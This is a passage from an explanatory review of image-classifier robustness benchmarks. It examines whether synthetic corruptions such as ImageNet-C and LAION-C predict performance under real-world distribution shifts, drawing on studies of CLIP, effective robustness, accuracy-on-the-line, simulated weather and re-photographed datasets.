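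An earlier experiment had seemed to point the other way. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed every training image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, although a model trained on ImageNet alone, with similar accuracy on photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. According to the 2024 study, CLIP needed examples of the style but not near-copies of the test images. After a similar removal covering six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the training images were still renditions, so CLIP could still learn what drawings look like from drawings of other things.

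The same may be true of blur and noise, but exposure to web data has clearly not made CLIP robust to every corruption in ImageNet-C. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for plain CLIP, ranging from 55.0% on brightened images to 13.0% on images with Gaussian noise. Accuracy was only 33.5% even with JPEG compression, which is common on the web. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and its larger parent collection had an average failure rate of 25.1% on ImageNet-C, while a CLIP model of the same size, trained on about two billion web images, averaged 33.3%. However, the model with the lowest failure rate, 15.4%, was a larger one trained on web data.

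The argument that ImageNet-C is now familiar is therefore stronger for some corruptions than for others. Mild blur and compression are common online, but heavy artificial noise is rare, and CLIP lost much of its accuracy on digits with very little noise. Familiarity could also help less when captions don't mention the corruption or when the web images are less severely corrupted than the test images.

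### Six distortions meant to be new

To test models on something they had probably not met, Li, Klein and colleagues created six artificial distortions, each at five severities:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, slightly bent strokes.
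- Geometric shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Applying these transformations to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs gave 131,040 test images. The task has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing is right about 6% of the time. The highest severity was tuned so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

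To check that the images were unfamiliar, they calculated the Fréchet distance between each test set and LAION in the features of a CLIP model. This distance compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of two sets of features:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

The Fréchet distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C's images are further from typical web images. But this distance compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggests that a small share of similar training images can be enough to raise a model's score. Searching for the web images closest to each distortion would be a better check. Li, Klein and colleagues also point out that models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but this is weak evidence of unfamiliarity because the researchers chose LAION-C's severity levels to be hard.

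### How did people and models compare?

Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. They also collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory, giving them 2.5 seconds to view each image and another 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the five severities. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers.

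| | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best observer | Average observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
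| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best models match or exceed the best observers overall. Li, Klein and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which people were far ahead. If anything, the comparison favors people. Each observer worked with only two of the distortions, so the best observer's overall score combines the top results for six distortions and may represent several people. However, the models had no time limit.

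EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, it trails the best observer by 1.7 to 9.2 points. At the highest severity, the shapes cover 93% of the object on average and the stickers cover 92%, so a model that still gets the class right may be relying on the background. This works on ImageNet photographs, where fish usually appear with water or anglers, but it would fail for a fish in an unusual place.

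The EVA models may also have been trained on a similar problem. Their pre-training hid patches of images and trained the network to fill in the missing information. Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that this kind of training helps with covered objects. If so, part of the EVA models' advantage again comes from familiarity, even though the stickers and shapes themselves were new.

The models' mistakes differed from people's. Li, Klein and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

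κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images that the model and the person both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If each is right on 60% of images, p_e is 52%. The highest values were around 0.45, which in this example would mean a p_o of about 74%.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models would probably score higher on LAION-C. Some evidence comes from *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which uses a different set of images to test how people group separate parts into a whole. People were right 71.9% of the time, GPT-5 78.5% and GPT-5.1 81.2%. Error consistency was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.43 for GPT-5.1, not far below the human ceiling of 0.49. These results are little evidence about mosaics or glitches, but they suggest that models can now exceed average human accuracy without making very different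 mistakes from people.

### Can training solve the new distortions too?

Models might have scored low on LAION-C because its distortions destroy the information needed to recognize the object. To test this, Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images altered with the same six distortions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
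| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted images | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The average over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images are solvable. The figures for shapes and stickers are less reliable than the rest because the paper's breakdown by severity implies different averages for those two.

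The experiment also shows that a developer could raise a model's LAION-C score by 30 points by training on the six distortions, without making the model more robust to anything else. Li, Klein and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images are public, and later datasets collected from the web could include them by accident.

### Are strange distortions worth testing?

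An obvious objection to LAION-C is that no ordinary camera produces its images. A distortion strange enough to be missing from billions of web images is unlikely to occur in deployment, where glare or a dirty lens is much more likely. Li, Klein and colleagues accept that the distortions are highly artificial, but reply that the set serves as a proxy for unforeseen inputs. On this view, recognizing a dog made of vertical strokes shows that a model can handle unexpected inputs, even if it never encounters that distortion in deployment.

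The reply works only if robustness to one unfamiliar change carries over to others, and the evidence for this is mixed. LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models fairly similarly. Across 40 models, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.66, so the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. But Mintun and colleagues found that gains from augmentation carry over mainly between changes that look alike. Even within LAION-C, the vision transformer BEiT-v2-L scored 43.8% on stickers, above EVA02-L and the best observer, but only 11.8% on geometric shapes. Both distortions cover parts of the object, yet a developer who had tested only on stickers would have had little warning of the failure on shapes.

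## Do results on transformed images predict results under real-world shifts?

Results on transformed images predict results under some real-world shifts but not others. In one study, simulated snow was a good guide to real snow, but simulated fog was a poor guide to real fog. Models that do well on corrupted images usually do well on new photographs too, but much of this agreement arises because some models classify every kind of image better. Studies that subtract this general advantage find a much weaker link.

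### Effective robustness

Suppose that model A classifies 80% of ordinary test images correctly and 75% of shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points where A loses only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this pair to argue that accuracy on shifted images does not measure robustness by itself. A model with higher ordinary accuracy should do better on shifted images anyway, so they measure what is left after allowing for that. The effective robustness of a model f is

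ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. To find β, Taori and colleagues put the accuracies on a logit scale, log(p/(1−p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. They then fit a line to the results of models trained without any robustness technique.

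How A and B compare depends on the baseline. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on the shifted images, and those with 90% typically score 80%, then A has an effective robustness of 7 points and B of −4 points.

A technique can raise ρ and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets while leaving the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a technique is added to a model. A useful technique improves both ρ and relative robustness.

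### Corruptions and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions and several adversarial attacks. The natural conditions included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles.

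Among the models that were not ordinary, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

However, ImageNetV2 leaves little variation for a corruption score to predict. Standard accuracy predicts the ordinary models' accuracy on it almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. The largest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues highlight among the more accurate models is 2.1 points, and chance alone can move a score on 10,000 images by about half a point. Still, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural test sets, including some where models differ more.

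Adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to fool them, were one exception. They had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two of the natural tests, which take short runs of similar video frames and count only the frame on which the model does worst. But adversarial training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and on the shifted frames they were 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than the same ResNet-50 trained without it. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together gave a better result, an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

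Robustness to brightness changes or to Gaussian blur also correlated more strongly with results on new photographs than average robustness across corruptions did. However, models trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

Larger and more diverse training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and models pre-trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. The content of the extra images seems to matter more than their number. Cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, and in later experiments CLIP needed drawings in its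 training data to recognize drawings.

### Choosing corruptions that differ from one another

A possible reason for the weak link is that the usual corruptions are too much alike. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested whether a more varied selection predicts natural shifts better. They began by measuring how far training on one corruption protects against another. Let m₁ and m₂ be models trained on corruptions 1 and 2, and let s be the same network trained only on clean images. Write R₁(m) for a model's accuracy on corruption 1 divided by its accuracy on clean images, and R₂(m) for the same ratio on corruption 2. The overlap score is

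½ × [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s)) ]

with negative values set to zero. Suppose that training on corruption 2 raises R₂ from 0.5 to 0.9, while training on corruption 1 raises it to 0.7. The first fraction is then one half, because training on corruption 1 gives half the protection that direct training does.

The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Calculate the overlap score for every pair among 40 corruptions.
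2. Group corruptions that have similar patterns of scores. This produced six categories: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts, colour distortions and a mixed group.
3. For each design, such as three corruptions from each of two categories, draw 1,000 benchmarks at random.
4. Measure how much accuracy 21 models lose on each benchmark, and correlate these losses with the same models' losses on a natural test set.

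A separate check supported the categories. Across the 21 models, losses on two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories.

The next table gives the mean correlations with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 models misclassify them, and the average over five natural test sets.

| Corruptions in the benchmark | ImageNet-A | Average of five |
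|---|---|---|
| 6, from two categories | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| 6, from three categories | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| 6, from all six categories | 0.701 | 0.716 |
| 18, from all six categories | 0.729 | 0.748 |

Drawing six corruptions from all six categories instead of two raised the correlation with ImageNet-A from 0.667 to 0.701, or from 44% to 49% of variation explained. The correlation also rose on the other four natural test sets, so variety probably helps, but only a little. With 21 models, however, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.87, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the models are variants of the same network.

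Using more varied corruptions did not always improve the correlation. On ImageNetV2, the 18 balanced corruptions had a correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.857 for ImageNet-C and 0.920 for ImageNet-P, the existing benchmarks. Laugros and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### Street scenes in real bad weather

Weather allows a more direct comparison, because a simulated condition has a real counterpart. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They took models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and tested them on corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, which contains similar scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow.

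The score was mean intersection over union. Intersection over union is the area where the prediction and the true label for a class overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The mean is taken over classes. All corruptions were at severity 3 of 5.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
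| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, but add that some individual corruptions are not. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study with 76 segmentation models, also endorses synthetic corruptions as a proxy.

The rows for single conditions are harder to explain with a simple rule. Simulated snow had the highest correlation, even though it looks quite unlike real snow. The frost corruption, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog about twice as well as simulated fog did. One plausible reason is that the standard fog corruption spreads haze over the picture regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness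 corruption makes images lighter.

### One set of scores, three correlations

The studies' results seem to conflict most on ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857 between it and ImageNet-C, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24 between it and a similar set of corruptions. Much of the difference can come from the measure each study correlates. Agnihotri and colleagues use raw performance, Laugros and colleagues use the loss of accuracy, and Taori and colleagues use effective robustness.

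An invented example with four models shows how much this choice can matter. Each number in brackets is the accuracy expected from an ordinary model that does equally well on unshifted images.

| Model | Unshifted | Corrupted | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 70 | 42 (40) | 59 (58) |
| X | 76 | 47 (49) | 64 (65) |
| Y | 82 | 56 (58) | 73 (72) |
| Z | 88 | 69 (67) | 78 (79) |

The raw accuracies on corrupted images and new photographs have a correlation of 0.97, because both rise from W to Z. The accuracy losses have a correlation of 0.52. For effective robustness, the models score +2, −2, −2 and +2 on corrupted images and +1, −1, +1 and −1 on new photographs, so the correlation is exactly zero. In this example, robustness to corruption does not predict robustness to new photographs, but comparing raw accuracies or accuracy losses would suggest that it does.

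Measuring loss of accuracy only partly avoids this problem, since better models often lose less under every shift. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that their models had comparable ordinary accuracies, but the models range from ResNet-18, which scores about 70% on ImageNet, to a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on web images, which scores about 84%. The problem is worse with ImageNet-A, where losses largely reflect ordinary accuracy. In Taori and colleagues' tests, models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

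The right measure depends on the decision. Raw accuracy suits someone choosing between two finished models, who needs to know which will make fewer mistakes and may not care why. A researcher who wants to know whether training on blur will help with a new camera needs effective robustness, because a more accurate model could do better on both blurred images and the new camera's images for unrelated reasons.

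### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for estimating how much of a raw correlation can be explained by the models' general quality. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on unshifted data. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, usually below the line marking equal accuracy on both.

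The lines are clearest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness changes | 0.940 |
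| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |

Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of ordinary training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

These figures imply that synthetic and natural results would be very highly correlated even if they were related only through unshifted accuracy. Suppose that unshifted accuracy has a correlation of r₁ with corrupted accuracy and r₂ with accuracy on new photographs, and that the remaining variation in the two is unrelated. The correlation between corrupted accuracy and accuracy on new photographs is then r₁ × r₂. For simulated fog and CIFAR-10.2, this is √0.990 × √0.997, or about 0.99. A researcher who found that correlation might conclude that accuracy under fog was an excellent proxy for accuracy on a new test set, when unshifted accuracy would have served just as well.

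The same reasoning applies to the segmentation study. If performance on clean Cityscapes images correlated at 0.87 with performance on corrupted images and also with performance on ACDC, that alone could produce the overall correlation of 0.76. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found some correlation, though not a perfect one, between ordinary performance and performance under the worst corruption. The best test would be whether corruption scores predict performance in real weather better than clean scores do, because otherwise they aren't worth the trouble.

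But general quality should raise every raw correlation, so it cannot explain why the correlation between simulated and real fog was only 0.349. This weak correlation is stronger evidence against the fog simulation than the high overall correlation is in favor of corruptions in general.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the lines arise. Two classes form round clouds of points with the same spread. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier in a space with many dimensions, the result is approximately

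Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(unshifted accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, for example, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to about 81.5%, or from 99% to about 94.8%. The random movement has little effect because, with so many dimensions, it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any direction the classifier uses. That reasoning fails if the shift is aimed at the classifier, as in an adversarial attack, or if extra training data contained information about the shift.

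### Where the line breaks

Gaussian noise produced one of the least regular relationships between unshifted and shifted accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, unshifted accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues then added noise with the same covariance as the images, so that it was strong in the patterns that vary strongly between images and weak in the others. With this noise, unshifted accuracy explained 93% of the variation.

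Ordinary noise destroys fine detail first, so a noise benchmark separates networks that have the same clean accuracy but rely on fine detail to different degrees. The score therefore adds information to clean accuracy, but it helps predict performance under a real shift only if that shift also damages fine detail.

Accuracy on the training distribution can also fail to predict accuracy under a natural shift. In Camelyon17-WILDS, the task is to decide whether small images of tissue contain a tumour, and the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Among models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

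In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on unshifted data did worse on shifted data. They warn that the common practice of choosing models by unshifted accuracy then discards the models that do best on shifted data, so studies that follow it may miss the inverse pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can cause this pattern. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorize the wrong labels, and it then makes errors when those features change.

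These exceptions limit what anyone can infer from ordinary accuracy alone. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how to look for a linear trend without labels. When the accuracies of a group of networks follow a line, the rate at which pairs of them agree tends to follow nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires only the images.

### A closer look at simulated weather

Results in *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) suggest that how a corruption is constructed can determine which system looks better. The paper compared systems that track a camera's movement from its video, a task that robots and self-driving cars depend on. Two of the systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, use neural networks. The researchers altered one recorded drive in 115 ways and measured the error in the estimated path.

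DPVO had a smaller error than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons using ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, noise and contrast changes. But DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons using a set of corruptions most of which depend on the scene's depth, such as fog that thickens with distance. A team that tested only with the ordinary corruptions would have chosen DPVO.

Thomas and colleagues then compared combined corruptions with real recordings. The table gives DROID-SLAM's advantage in metres, so a negative number means DPVO did better.

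| Simulated condition | Advantage | Real condition | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with altered contrast | 17.96 | Rainy afternoon | 16.40 |
| Fog with altered contrast | 2.27 | Cloudy winter morning | 5.15 |
| Altered brightness and contrast | 5.51 | Cloudy evening | −10.85 |

The simulation correctly predicted which system would do better in rain and winter, but not in the evening. Thomas and colleagues point out that changing brightness and contrast does not reproduce headlights, uneven lighting, sensor noise or a camera's automatic exposure. The agreement for rain is encouraging, but there was only one real recording per condition. The recordings also differed in route, and even on clear video the better system depended on the route. Random guessing would get at least two of the three conditions right half the time.

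Making a simulation look realistic does not show that it predicts how models rank under real conditions. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until certain image statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather photographs. *CrowdCC* notes that this checks appearance and not whether the ranking of models carries over. In the segmentation study, the snow images looked wrong to people but still ranked the models well, which suggests that a simulation can predict rankings without looking realistic.

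*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared image classifiers that were fine-tuned, trained from scratch or trained to copy another network's attention patterns. Their order on natural shifts also did not hold on ImageNet-C, where the fine-tuned network scored 0.755, the one trained from scratch 0.722 and those trained to copy attention about 0.71. The paper tested only one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch, so the order on ImageNet-C could change with more runs.

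Methods for predicting a model's accuracy without labels also perform differently on synthetic and natural shifts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods on eight image datasets, each with a synthetic and a natural shift. On five of the eight, the method with the smallest error on the synthetic shift was not the best on the natural one. On the Living-17 dataset, a method that compares distributions of predicted probabilities was off by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the images were corrupted. It was off by 13.9 points on the natural shift, where the test images show different varieties of the same animals.

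### The same blur from different causes

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe such mismatches. It classifies every degradation by its cause and its visible effect. The cause can lie in the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, or the later transfer of the file. The eleven kinds of effect include noise, blur, compression and changes in lighting.

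Blur shows why both are necessary. An out-of-focus lens blurs objects according to their distance, movement blurs them along its direction, and noise-reduction software may smooth the whole picture evenly. A model that performs well on one of these may fail on another, even though all three are called blur.

Becker and colleagues also measured how much each corruption changes an image. At severity 3, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 12.3 decibels for the standard fog corruption and 26.7 for JPEG compression. A lower ratio means a larger change, and this gap corresponds to a squared pixel error roughly 28 times as large for fog. An average over corruptions at "severity 3" therefore mixes changes of very different sizes. The ratio does not measure how hard an image is to recognize, because fog can brighten every pixel while leaving the objects visible.

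They then tested object detectors on 59 kinds of degradation, 16 of which imitate camera or system faults. The detectors failed abruptly on these imitated faults in ways that the usual corruptions did not reproduce. But the faults were programmed changes to existing photographs, so the experiment does not show how detectors respond when a camera fails. The classification also does not explain the segmentation results. It describes simulated and real fog in the same way, yet results on simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than results on simulated fog did.

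### Photographing the photographs

Researchers can include the camera's effects by displaying existing images and photographing them again. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES this way in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 pictures of them, with the room lights on or off and different settings for sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and lens opening.

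A camera often changes an image in several ways at once, while digital edits usually apply those changes separately. In a dark room, a camera can raise its sensitivity, which adds noise, or keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. It can also fail to record detail in the shadows, which later processing can't recover, whereas a program that darkens a finished photograph starts with that detail. Baek and colleagues found that existing digital augmentations did not cover these camera shifts. Training on both digital and camera changes improved robustness on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES, which suggests that the two kinds of change overlap but can't replace each other.

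However, a photograph of an existing photograph is still partly artificial. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, examined a successor to ImageNet-ES that uses printed images instead of a screen. They made their own prints of 20 of its images and photographed them in four ways, varying print size and camera zoom. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of 12 classifiers with two ways of setting the exposure. Lens chooses the setting on which the classifier is most confident.

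| Setup | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | 28.4 | 49.0 |
| Small print, no zoom | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Small print, zoom | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| Large print, no zoom | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Large print, zoom | 87.6 | 87.0 |

Printing the same images larger raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 points, so much of the difficulty came from the print rather than the lighting. Lens also went from leading by about 21 points on the published benchmark to trailing slightly in all four new setups. The lighting and camera also differed from the original, so print size and zoom may not fully explain this reversal.

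In a pilot study with real objects, Lens again had no average advantage. The study used only four objects under three kinds of lighting, so a single image changed a classifier's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. Together with the prints, it still shows that using a real camera isn't enough to make a benchmark realistic, and that researchers also have to vary the setup.

### What changes in a real shift

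A rotation benchmark changes one known factor, but much more can change in a real-world shift. One example is FMoW-WILDS, a dataset from *WILDS*, which is a collection of tests built from shifts that arise in applications. The model must identify the use of a building or piece of land in a satellite image. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the model's accuracy in the world region where it does worst.

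Cities grow and satellites improve between the two periods, and regions differ in climate and building styles, so a developer cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which of these factors is responsible. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the label proportions also differ between African and other regions. The Beta rotation benchmark keeps the class proportions fixed.

Real-world shifts can also change the background. A model may have learned to recognize airports partly from the grass around them, a cue that would fail for an airport in a desert. Rotating the images doesn't reveal this problem, because the airports are still surrounded by grass.

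Some test images may also lie outside the training distribution's support, such as pictures of a type of solar farm that nobody had built by 2013. The label distribution p(y|x) may also differ between regions, in which case the shift is no longer pure covariate shift. This happens, for example, if buildings that look the same from above are mostly schools in one region and mostly offices in another.

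The shift in FMoW-WILDS is complicated, but its results follow one of the clean linear trends that Miller and colleagues found, with an R² of 0.984. The erratic results came from Camelyon17, where the shift arises largely from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue, which seems much closer to a simple colour transformation. The number of factors that change is therefore a poor guide to how well other scores will predict the result.

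Natural benchmarks also have a selection problem. *WILDS* (2020) includes only datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy, and leaves out real shifts that did little harm. It shows that real shifts can be damaging, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are.

### Why test on transformed images at all?

Even when transformed images predict real-world results poorly, they help researchers find faults, because researchers know which transformation caused each failure. Thomas and colleagues found that ORB-SLAM2, an older tracker that follows distinctive points in the image, returned no usable path under Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow at any severity they recorded, but performed much better under brightness changes and compression. An engineer can therefore reduce noise in the video before the tracker receives it.

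In the same tests, the two neural trackers always returned a path, but its error exceeded 100 metres under many of the depth-aware and combined corruptions. This is more dangerous than a tracker that stops working, because the car gets no warning that it should respond, for example by switching to another sensor. The weakness is worth fixing even if the simulated rain is not exactly the right strength.

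Transforming images also takes far less work than taking new photographs. Yuan and colleagues had to take 12,000 photographs to test 20 images, because they photographed each print 150 times in each of their four setups. A program can corrupt 50,000 images and repeat the test after every change to a model.

In some cases, the transformation is itself the real-world shift. For example, a service that compresses its users' photographs as JPEG files can apply the same compression to its test images. Robustness to adversarial changes matters for security even if it doesn't predict accuracy on new photographs, because an attacker can make such changes deliberately. Taori and colleagues say that their results are not a reason to stop research on either kind of robustness.
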